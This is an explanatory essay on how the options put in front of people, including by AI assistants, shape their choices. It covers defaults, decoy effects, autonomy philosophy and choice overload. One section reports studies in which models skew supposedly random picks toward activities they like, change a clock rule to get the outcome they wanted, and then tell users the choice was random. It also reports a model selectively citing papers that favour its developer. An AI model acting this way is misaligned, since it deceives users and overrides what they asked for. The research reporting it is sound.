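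Being able to leave matters as much here as it does for Romer and Rosenthal's voters. In an extension of their model, Banchio and colleagues give the user an alternative outside the conversation, whose value the assistant doesn't know. The assistant must then sometimes show her several options, and every hotel must have some chance of appearing, since any one of them might be the only one that would keep her from leaving. If she will stay whatever happens, and knows nothing about the hotels the assistant leaves out, the company does best by showing her only its favourite. Leaving out the other three hotels would lead her to the one worth 1, which questions could never have done.

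Real users seem to follow some suggestions and ignore others. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 825,000 exchanges from 300 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained their own records under European data protection law. ChatGPT proposed a direction for the conversation in about 43% of exchanges, and users took up roughly two in five of these proposals. Between late 2022 and early 2026, the share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50%. These figures rely on a language model's classifications, and they don't show whether users gave way or thought a suggestion was good. Still, users did not take up most of the suggestions, whereas a user who has to pick one of the groups she is offered can't turn them all down.

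### Assistants with nothing to sell

An assistant usually has no commission to earn, as when it drafts a note declining a wedding invitation. Assistants that promote sponsored products, like those in some recent shopping experiments, clearly do have a goal of their own, but if they are exceptions, the hotel example may not matter much.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can favour particular outcomes when nobody has asked them to. In one test, models first rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 by how much they liked them. In separate conversations, a group of friends in Los Angeles who couldn't agree on their weekend plans asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. An unbiased model would pick disliked activities as often as liked ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often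 the model picked it was 0.82.

Betley and colleagues then gave the models a clock that they could use to make a random choice, for instance by picking the first activity if the last digit was even. The correlation for GPT-5.5 fell only to 0.53, because the model often read the clock first and then decided on the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between a mountain hike and a nightclub, and it changed the rule when the time would have favoured the nightclub, so it chose the hike either way. With a simulated coin, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation for GPT-5.5 was 0.14. The models mostly told the friends that the choice had been random.

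Another test comes closer to writing a list of options. A user with an interesting job is offered a duller one that pays more, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with two-sentence summaries. Betley and colleagues varied which companies the user named. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason not to worry that the new job is dull. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 listed that paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. When Anthropic had made the offer, it also summarised the paper slightly more favourably to taking the job. It then mentioned a possible conflict of interest in just over half of its answers, but a user who read the warning still wouldn't know which papers were missing.

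These effects are often small and vary widely between models. OpenAI's models showed no preference for their own company in the job test, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 picked activities without bias when they had the most time to reason. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so their results aren't a basis for ranking one company's models against another's. The models may also have been choosing what they judged best for the friends, since the activities a model liked were mostly the ones it thought good for people. Even if they acted out of something like concern, they would still be overriding a request for a random choice.

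The assistant in the hotel example plans its conversation, but a model can influence what people choose without planning. A mild leaning is enough if it affects which options appear, and a model that tends to write very similar candidate responses narrows the choice even if it has no leaning.

An AI's leaning is hard to detect from its recommendations alone. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, work out what a check would involve. In their model, the AI may misread a menu before recommending one option from it. For example, when asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, it may interpret "economics" too broadly and suggest a paper from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas show that every recommendation can agree with the user's preferences even though the AI's ranking differs from hers. If the AI overlooks the same hotel in every menu, for instance,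 the user cannot tell from its recommendations where it ranks that hotel.

An observer can recover the full ranking if the AI never confuses two different menus and the observer sees what it recommends from every menu. Four hotels make 11 menus of two or more, and ten hotels make 1,013. The AI might still suggest things that aren't available. If it suggests only available options, the check is the consistency test from revealed preference, applied to the AI's recommendations instead of a person's choices. Kops and Tsakas also assume that the AI always gives the same answer to the same menu, which language models often don't. Researchers can get closer to such a check than users can, because they can ask the same question thousands of times and change one detail, as Betley and colleagues did with the names of the companies.

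## When a preference shaped by the options is still the chooser's own

A restaurant offers chicken and steak. A diner who knows nothing about the cook orders chicken, because a bad cook can ruin a steak. Then the waiter mentions that there are frog's legs too. The diner doesn't want frog's legs, but he takes them as a sign of a skilled kitchen and switches to steak. The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told a version of this story in 1957.

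If enough diners think this way, adding frog's legs to the menu raises the share who order steak. Stable values combined with random error can't explain that increase. Although the menu influenced the diner's choice, the choice is still his own, because his tastes never changed. He likes a good steak more than chicken and chicken more than a bad steak, and he learned from the longer menu which kind of steak to expect.

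The economist Amartya Sen also describes a man who will visit an acquaintance for tea but goes home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. In another of his cases, a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl because taking it would be greedy, though she would have taken it if there had been another beside it. Sen concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something besides the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms. In a 1997 paper he added that it can matter who does the choosing. A guest may be delighted if the host puts him in the most comfortable chair but unwilling to head for it himself. Similarly, someone might happily use the flattering biography an assistant wrote for her but be embarrassed to pick the most flattering of three.

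How far this defends a choice among a chatbot's options depends on how the chatbot produced them. A restaurant that lists frog's legs has to be able to cook them, so the diner's inference is sound. A chatbot can add a draft with almost no effort, and partly by chance. If a very formal fourth draft convinces the woman declining the wedding that her cousin's family expects formality, she may be treating a random draw as evidence, in which case she would still be acting on her own values but with bad information.

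### Standing by a preference

Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that nobody has a fully formed will "blossoming out of nowhere". Philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, therefore look for what distinguishes influences that leave a preference a person's own from those that don't.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 answer is that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving, so when he gives in, he isn't acting on the will he wants to have. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences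 that motivate her, and that the way she comes to identify with them must meet certain conditions, which hypnosis, for instance, would violate. He later dropped the requirement that she identify with her desires and asked only that she be able to question whether she does.

On this view, the woman's wish to propose a spring dinner can be hers even though the idea came from draft B. If she thinks it over the next day and is glad to be someone who makes such offers, the wish counts as hers.

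The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a dilemma about what it means to "identify" with a desire. If it only means admitting to having the desire, an addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, people would lack autonomy whenever they acted on traits that are plainly theirs but that they don't much like.

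A person's reflective judgments can also come from the same influence as her desires. Marilyn Friedman imagines a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have disobedient desires like that one. Frankfurt's model favours the wish to be obedient because it is a desire about her other desires, though her reluctance to wash the dishes looks more like her own. Checking that wish against a still higher desire raises the same question about where the higher desire came from.

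With low-stakes menus, the more ordinary problem is that people may endorse whichever option they end up with. The woman would probably have stood by draft A if she had sent that instead, and the user whom an assistant steered to a hotel worth 6 to her would be content with it if asked. Endorsement can show that a choice isn't alien to someone, but not that she would have made the same choice from a fairer menu.

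### How the preference arose

Christman's own test looks at the preference's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

- she didn't resist the way it developed when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention
- her lack of resistance didn't come from something that inhibits self-reflection
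- her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The woman might not mind learning that the assistant had offered a warm draft because its developer trained it to be tactful. But she might well object if she learned that it had put an expensive flight first because the airline had paid, even if she still thought it a decent flight. Two equally satisfying choices can therefore get different results under Christman's test.

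The test also depends more on the person than on the technique. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly undermines autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. A man trying to eat less sugar might ask his assistant to leave desserts out of its meal suggestions. If the assistant left them out without being asked, because a diet company had paid for the omission, he would see the same menu but have a reason to resist.

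Mele notes that the rationality condition applies only to reflection on how a desire developed, and reports that Christman also wanted it to cover the person's present state. In later work, Christman asked whether the person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on it in light of its history. Both versions depend on what the person would think if she knew more, and her click doesn't record that. An experimenter can get closer to measuring it by telling buyers afterwards that an assistant steered them and offering to undo the purchase. Even then, people may keep a purchase out of inertia or to avoid looking foolish.

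### Wanting only what is on offer

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, meaning that people adjust what they want to what they can get. He uses it to criticize utilitarianism, the view that society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his preference poorly justifies keeping them from him.

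A chatbot that never included a blunt refusal among its drafts could produce the same circle. Users might come to think bluntness is rude and always pick gentle drafts, and the developer could take those picks as proof that people want them. Whether an assistant's influence lasts long enough for this to happen is an empirical question.

A person can adjust her preferences to her circumstances and still be autonomous. Elster approves of what he calls character planning, in which a person sees that some options are closed to her and deliberately cultivates a taste for the others. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks Elster never properly explains how these preferences differ from adaptive ones. Both kinds have causes, so that can't be the difference. Nor can unconscious formation, because the desire for food also forms unconsciously.

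Colburn proposes that the trouble is covert influence, meaning influence that explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience leaves wanting ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is nice. Anyone who learns the real explanation must either find another reason for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. The fox is in the same position. Once he knows that he thinks the grapes sour merely because they are out of reach, he can't go on thinking so for that reason.

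This test sorts many menu effects sensibly. The diner can admit that seeing frog's legs on the menu persuaded him to order steak, and it is still a good reason. A student who offered $56 for a keyboard because her social security number ended in high digits can't give that as her reason. The effect of position on a screen could pass or fail. It passes if someone knowingly takes the first of three similar drafts because she can't be bothered to read the others, but fails if she believes she weighed all three on their merits. Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for independence. An assistant that openly threatened to delete a user's files would pass this test, but the user's choice would not be free.

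### Ranking options from the choices alone

Economists who have only a record of choices can't apply any of these tests directly. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest a way to judge what is better for a person without asking what lies behind her choices. They hold that choices deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Their main rule is that x is unambiguously better than y if she never chooses y when x is available.

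Here is a record for three drafts in which the third changes her mind about the other two.

| Drafts available | Her choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| A and C | A |
| B and C | B |
| A, B and C | B |

She never chooses C when A or B is available, so both are unambiguously better than C. She chooses A from one menu and B from another, though both options are on both menus, so the rule doesn't rank either as unambiguously better than the other.

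A reward model still has to score both drafts. If a developer fitted the Bradley-Terry formula for longer menus to this record, C's score would be very low because she never picks it, and the gap between A's and B's scores would depend on how often each menu came up. If she saw A and B alone three times for every time she saw all three drafts, the formula would give A a 75% chance of beating B, or 25% if the proportions were reversed.

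Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids the cycles that let a trader take money from people with inconsistent preferences. Suppose A were unambiguously better than B, B than C, and C than A. Whatever someone picked from a menu of all three, something unambiguously better would be available, which contradicts the rule. The proof needs at least one relevant choice from every possible menu, so an analyst can't just discard inconvenient choices.

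The rule also never overrules a person, since whatever she chooses from a menu counts as one of the best options on it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. But it can still leave many pairs unranked. If a person would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one, the rule can't determine whether she should buy it for $30. A single careless choice of B over A, among a thousand choices of A, also leaves the two unranked. Applied literally to annotators' noisy judgments, the rule would rank very few responses.

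Analysts can reduce the ambiguity by leaving out choices made under conditions that confuse or manipulate people. If the woman picks A from three plain drafts but B from the same three when the assistant marks B "recommended", leaving out the second choice makes A unambiguously better than B. But if the recommendation reflected knowledge of her cousin, that choice may be the better guide to what she wants. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to decide openly which choices to leave out and, where possible, to use objective criteria. Those criteria have to come from outside the record of choices, as Sen argued.

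They also have to decide what counts as part of an option. They suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the car. Being first on the person's list is part of the circumstances in which she chooses, and it no longer applies if an assistant picks for her.

### The rational person inside

Other economists try to recover the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists attribute every inconsistency to the shell, but nobody explains how the agent inside thinks.

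In one field experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they chose unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon than after lunch. Being hungry now is a bad reason to choose a Mars bar for next week, but correcting for that error doesn't show whether a Mars bar or an apple is the right choice. In another experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Either or both figures could be distorted.

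Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, we can safely assume that customers want to pay less, so those who pick a more expensive tariff are making a mistake. Similarly, if one of two chatbot answers gets a date wrong, an annotator who prefers it for accuracy is making a mistake. Choices based on tone or length are more like the choice of snacks. A developer who corrects for annotators' preference for longer answers has to assume that this preference is a distortion rather than a taste.

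The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the criticisms of purified preferences and distinguished his own view from that of the behavioural economists under attack. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Another defence is that even if a person's true preferences depend on context, economists should work out which features of the context matter instead of giving up on true preferences.

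*The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification needs no inner agent if rationality is structural (whether a person's attitudes fit together) and not procedural (how she reasons). An economist could then ask which preferences would fit the rest of what she wants and believes, without supposing that a hidden part of her already holds them. This answers the complaint about psychology, but attitudes can often fit together in more than one way. In a famous puzzle that Infante and colleagues mention, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The standard theory of rational choice requires them to change one of these preferences, but changing either would satisfy it.

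*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the conflict as a set of incompatible principles. Two of them are that what is good for a person shouldn't depend on irrelevant context, and that she is the authority on what is good for her. If the woman's choice between A and B changes when an irrelevant C appears, an economist has to give up one principle and accept either that one of her choices was wrong and somebody else may overrule it, or that what is good for her depends on which drafts she happened to see.

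### Valuing the opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, had already offered an alternative in a 2004 paper. His opportunity criterion judges an arrangement by what it allows people to choose, whether or not their preferences are coherent. Adding an option to a menu gives a person more opportunity. The woman therefore has more opportunity with three drafts than with the first two, even though she would choose differently from each menu. Applying the criterion doesn't require working out which choice expresses her true preference.

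The criterion is easy to apply when an assistant leaves out a hotel that pays no commission and the chooser has no other way to get it. But comparing menus by what they contain doesn't help when each has something the other lacks, such as when one offers two warm drafts and the other two funny ones. It also implies that extra options never do harm, which is hard to accept if a long list makes people give up.

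A greater difficulty with chatbots is that users can usually type something else, which makes it hard to say what a menu leaves out. Counting only the drafts on the screen as opportunities means that every menu leaves out nearly everything, but if anything a person could ask for counts, even the worst menu leaves out nothing. A sensible answer lies between the two and depends on how easily she could think of the missing option and get it, so judging it requires knowing something about her as well as the menu.

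### Assistants that can change what people want

Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have run into the same problem. They often represent what a person wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Standard methods assume that this function stays fixed while the system acts. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead let the system's actions change the person's reward function, so the same outcome can get a different number before and after the change.

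Suppose a user values careful letters at 6 and quick texts at 2, and an assistant can write texts much more easily. Over some months, it could bring her to value texts at 9 and letters at 3. An assistant that maximises her satisfaction at the end will change her preferences, because 9 is more than 6. By her original values, she would then be getting texts worth 2 instead of letters worth 6. An assistant that stuck to her original values would leave her preferences alone, but it would also work against changes she might be glad of, such as learning to enjoy a difficult kind of music. An assistant that acted only when both her earlier and later values supported the action would be safer, but it might hardly ever act.

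Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for cases where an AI system can influence people's preferences. They find that each definition may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing training methods may reward a system for questionable influence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. They reject the idea that an AI system should simply maximise the satisfaction of preferences, whether those of one person or the combined preferences of many. They propose that a system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good travel agent doesn't hide hotels for a commission, even from customers who would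 never find out or wouldn't mind. We can therefore condemn this kind of steering without having to identify the customer's true preference. But people bring their existing preferences to a negotiation about standards, and whoever drafts the proposals has agenda power there as well.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. A developer that measures only how well a system satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. The user who came to prefer texts would give the assistant excellent ratings. To find out whether the assistant had changed her preferences, the developer would need to know what it offered her over those months and what similar people came to prefer without it.

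## How far defaults, added options and long lists move choices

Researchers can measure how much a menu changes people's choices by giving similar people different menus. Psychologists and marketing researchers have done this for decades with beer, televisions, pensions and jam. They change the default, add an option that hardly anyone wants, or make the list longer. Changing the default often shifts choices by tens of percentage points. The other changes usually have smaller effects, and some famous results shrank or disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments with more realistic goods.

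### Defaults

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a state with its own rules on organ donation. When residents had to sign up to be donors, 42% agreed to donate. When residents were donors unless they objected, 82% remained donors. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% agreed to donate. Changing the default took only a click, so saving effort can't explain much of the difference.

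About four in five people were willing to donate their organs, if those who had to choose without a default were typical. Making donation the default barely changed that figure, but when non-donation was the default, nearly half of the willing donors were counted as non-donors. Johnson and Goldstein also compared countries. About 12% of Germans had consented to donate, against more than 99% of Austrians, whose law presumes consent. But the Austrian figure is a poor measure of willingness because it includes everyone who has never objected, even people who have never thought about it.

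Defaults also affect real financial decisions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan. With automatic enrolment, 86% took part, compared with about 50% when employees had to sign up. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier recruits had picked.

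These are some of the most striking results, but *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes the effects in recent research as smaller and less consistent. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted decisions by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the researchers explain that people choosing between two options pick the preselected one 27 percent more. That fits a rise from 50% to 77%, which is roughly equivalent to 0.68 standard deviations when opinion is evenly split. The same conversion gives about one standard deviation for the organ donation experiment.

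Results varied widely around the average. Most of the 58 studies found that people favoured the default, but several found no clear effect and two found the reverse. Defaults had a larger effect on consumer decisions and a smaller one on environmental decisions. According to *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, defaults work about as well in the field as in the laboratory.

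A default can also fail. *When a Nudge Isn't Enough* (Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with low-income Americans who were due a tax refund. Directing part of the refund into savings bonds unless people objected had no effect on how much they saved. Many had already decided how to spend the money.

### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice from whoever set it (endorsement). Or they may treat it as something they already have and judge the alternatives against it, so that switching feels like a loss (endowment). In a comparison of existing studies, defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment seemed to be at work. The studies also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

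McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested more directly whether people read a default as an endorsement. Participants acting as policymakers were more likely to make organ donation the default if they were willing to be donors themselves. Other participants, told only what the default was, were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought people should be donors when donation was the default. The inference was reasonable because the default did carry information about the policymakers' views.

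Whose preference the outcome expresses depends on which explanation applies, although the record of the choice is the same in each case. If an employee stays in a pension plan because the form is tedious, the result mostly reflects her employer's decision. If she takes the default as advice from someone who understands pensions, she is acting on her own wish for a secure retirement, much as the diner acted on his own taste when seeing frog's legs on the menu led him to order steak. If she stays because leaving now feels like a loss, the default has changed how much she values the plan.

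### The argument over missing studies

A pooled average will be too high if journals prefer positive results. Small studies are especially misleading, because a small study can usually reach statistical significance only when it happens to overestimate the effect. If the other small studies go unpublished, a meta-analysis averages the overestimates.

In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose any option. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations overall and 0.62 for defaults. They found signs of publication bias and calculated that the overall average would fall to 0.31 if the bias were moderate and to 0.08 if it were severe.

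Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. When they combined several statistical models of publication bias, the average effect fell to 0.04, enough to turn 50% into about 52%. For interventions that change the structure of a decision, including defaults, they estimated an effect of about 0.12, enough to turn 50% into about 55%, but the uncertainty range included both zero and fairly large effects.

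Maier and colleagues' title is easy to misread, because an average near zero across reminders, labels, plate sizes and defaults can include some that work well, and they found that the effects varied a great deal. Their method also depends on an assumption about why small studies report bigger effects. Publication bias is one reason, but researchers may also run small studies where they can tailor the intervention closely, in which case the effects really would be bigger. Publication bias can't account for a change of 36 points in a company's pension enrolment, but it does make 0.68 a poor forecast of a new default's effect.

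### A worse beer that helps a better one

A context effect is a change in preference between two options caused by the other options shown. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, described one that became a staple of marketing courses. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films for cameras and television sets, each described by two numbers. One choice of beer looked like this:

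| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1.80 | 50 |
| Good | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy costs the same as the cheap beer and tastes worse, so nobody has a reason to buy it. It costs less than the good beer, so only the cheap beer clearly beats it. Adding such a decoy tends to draw people towards the option that clearly beats it, which is called the attraction effect. A decoy at $3.00 with a quality of 70 would favour the good beer instead.

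Adding a decoy raised the favoured option's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. These results violate regularity, the rule in random utility theory that adding an option can't raise another option's share.

The effect was weaker when the same people made both choices. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The favoured options' share was 56% with the decoys and 53% without them. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

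They considered several explanations. Adding a decoy with a quality of 40 widens the quality range from 20 points to 30, so the 20-point gap between the two original beers may look smaller. But a decoy at 30 should then have helped the cheap beer even more, and moderate and extreme decoys of this kind both added about 13 points. Another possibility is that people compare options in pairs and prefer easy comparisons. The cheap beer is easy to compare with the decoy, and it comes out ahead.

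Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can best justify. A decoy gives them a reason to pick the cheap beer, which is plainly better than the decoy. As this account predicts, the attraction effect was stronger among students who expected to have to defend their choices in class than among students who had been promised confidentiality. Simonson later argued that psychologists exaggerate how often people construct their preferences.

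### The middle option

Simonson's idea also led him to predict the compromise effect, the tendency for an option to gain when the menu puts it in the middle. A person who can't decide between two qualities can justify taking some of each. He tested this with 372 students, using sets of three from these calculators:

| Calculator | Number of functions | Chance of needing repair within two years |
|---|---|---|
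| A | 8 | 1% |
| B | 16 | 3% |
| C | 24 | 5% |
| D | 32 | 7% |

When the choices were calculators A, B and C, 48% of students chose B, the middle option. Only 26% chose it when the choices were B, C and D, which put it at one end.

B's share fell by almost half, whereas stable preferences should have kept it the same or raised it. Suppose each student has a favourite balance between functions and reliability and likes calculators less the further they are from it. When A disappears, the students who liked A best should move to B, and nobody who preferred B to C should leave for D, which is even further than C from their favourite balance.

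Across five kinds of product, an option's share was about 17.5 points higher when it was the middle option. This compromise effect appeared even when the third option was out of stock. Students choosing between two calculator batteries took the 12-hour one 66% of the time when the list also included an unavailable 10-hour battery, and 40% of the time when the unavailable battery was a 16-hour one. Nobody could buy the extra battery, so it can't have taken buyers from either of the others. But expecting to justify the choice made little difference to the compromise effect, which is a problem for Simonson's explanation.

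### When a new option takes from its neighbours

A new option that people want tends to take choices away from the option it most resembles. This is called the similarity effect. The cat lovers who split between "cat" and "feline" are one example, and voters who split between two like-minded candidates are another. Decoys don't have this effect because almost nobody picks them.

The similarity effect can appear without anyone changing her mind. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, point out that a population of groups with different fixed tastes can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives even though each group obeys it. A shift in a population's overall choices is therefore weak evidence that a menu has influenced any individual.

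Regularity is a stricter test. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, but when C is added, 40% choose A, 48% choose B and 12% choose C. Among people who chose A or B, B's share has risen from 50% to 55%, which breaks the fixed ratios of the Bradley-Terry model. But B's share of all choices has fallen from 50% to 48%, so regularity holds, and stable values with a different kind of random error could still explain the result.

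Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, separated these measures in a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. Attraction, compromise and similarity effects robustly changed how people divided between the original options. The attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised an option's share of all picks. Nearly all the studies used one very specific arrangement of attributes, so it isn't clear how far the results extend to other menus.

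### Pictures, drinks and real goods

The attraction effect seemed less reliable once researchers stopped describing products only by numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) let people taste drinks and jelly beans, look at photographs of hotel rooms, or choose between familiar films. In one experiment, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a watery grape version. The attraction effect would have made normal grape more popular when the watery version was included. Instead, its share was 53% without the watery version and 39% with it, though a difference of that size could still be chance.

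The next experiments kept the options the same and changed only their presentation. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 bet from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. The results were similar for televisions. When picture quality appeared as a rating, a decoy raised the share choosing the television it was meant to favour from 33% to 57%. When sample images showed the quality instead, adding the decoy lowered that share from 53% to 35%.

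Four of five tests that used only numbers produced a significant attraction effect. None of the 27 tests in which people could experience or see at least one attribute, or learned about it without numbers, did. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce an often-repeated classroom example, in which a decoy raised an option's share from 32% to 84%. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts with 23 kinds of product, 11 of which produced reliable effects. Chance alone would produce about five false positives in 91 attempts at the usual 5% level, but Yang and Lynn had expected far more than 11 effects from the size of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect smaller.

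Huber, Payne and Puto, in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014), and Simonson, in *Vices and Virtues of Misguided Replications* (2014), replied that the effect should appear only if people have no firm preference between the main options and notice that the decoy is worse than one of them. Someone who loves cherry drinks won't switch to grape because a watery grape drink is added. A revolting decoy may also put people off similar options.

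The reply is fair for drinks and films, where most people know what they like, but it works less well for the bets. Both versions used the same bets, and hardly anyone picked the decoy when the bets were shown as wheels, so people seem to have noticed that it was worse. People in a related experiment also estimated the shaded areas accurately. Having numbers to compare seems to matter in itself.

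Later experiments have examined when decoys shift choices. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visible attributes that vary in amount, such as size, from those that vary in kind, such as flavour or style, and finds that pictures can produce the attraction effect when options differ in amount. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, ran two online experiments with 954 adults and found that context effects changed with how directly people could compare the values of different attributes. A designer could therefore strengthen or weaken a decoy's effect without changing any of the products.

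### Decoys in a supermarket

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025), Devine, Goulding and colleagues looked for the attraction effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British supermarket chain. They inferred each shopper's options from what other customers bought in the same shop that day, and measured quality by ratings on the wine app Vivino. They selected 20 pairs of popular wines. In each pair, shoppers bought the two wines about equally often, but one was cheaper and the other better rated.

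When neither wine clearly beat the rest of the selection, shoppers split evenly between the two. When one was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, its share rose by roughly one or two percentage points. The gain was bigger when it beat more of the other wines. Devine and colleagues estimate that, on the menus they analysed, a shift of that size towards more expensive wines would have earned the chain about £19,000 over the three months.

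The effect was much weaker among people who bought wine often, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis predicts. But these buyers may also have stopped reading the labels, or judged quality differently from the app. Wines also weren't assigned to shops at random, so a shop with many expensive bottles may have different customers. The analysis adjusted for the price, quality and number of wines on offer, but it couldn't adjust for every difference between customers.

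The same difficulty affects Tomlinson and Benson's results from hotel bookings. Their method searches large records of choices for context effects that need not be specified in advance. People picked more expensive hotels when the listed hotels had more stars, and seemed willing to pay more when more hotels were on sale. But travellers who want luxury search for it, so they see hotels with more stars. Tomlinson and Benson accept that their findings are correlations and suggest experiments to check them.

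### Too many jams

For *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. The table sometimes displayed 24 jams and sometimes 6. Of the shoppers who passed, 60% stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the small one.

The small display also sold more in total, with 31 purchases from 260 passing shoppers (12%), compared with 4 from 242 (less than 2%) for the large one. The difference therefore can't be due only to the large display attracting idle browsers. In another experiment, 74% of students wrote an optional extra-credit essay when offered 6 topics, and 60% did when offered 30.

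Choice overload occurs when having more options leads people to make worse or fewer decisions, or to be less satisfied. This is odd, because people can ignore some of the options. Suppose a shopper's liking for each jam is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of 6 jams will average 86, and the best of 24 will average 96. If looking at all 24 is too much trouble, she can taste any 6 and still expect the best to score 86. A long list can therefore hurt her only if she doesn't use this shortcut, for instance because she feels she ought to compare everything, or if she uses it but keeps thinking about the jams she didn't try.

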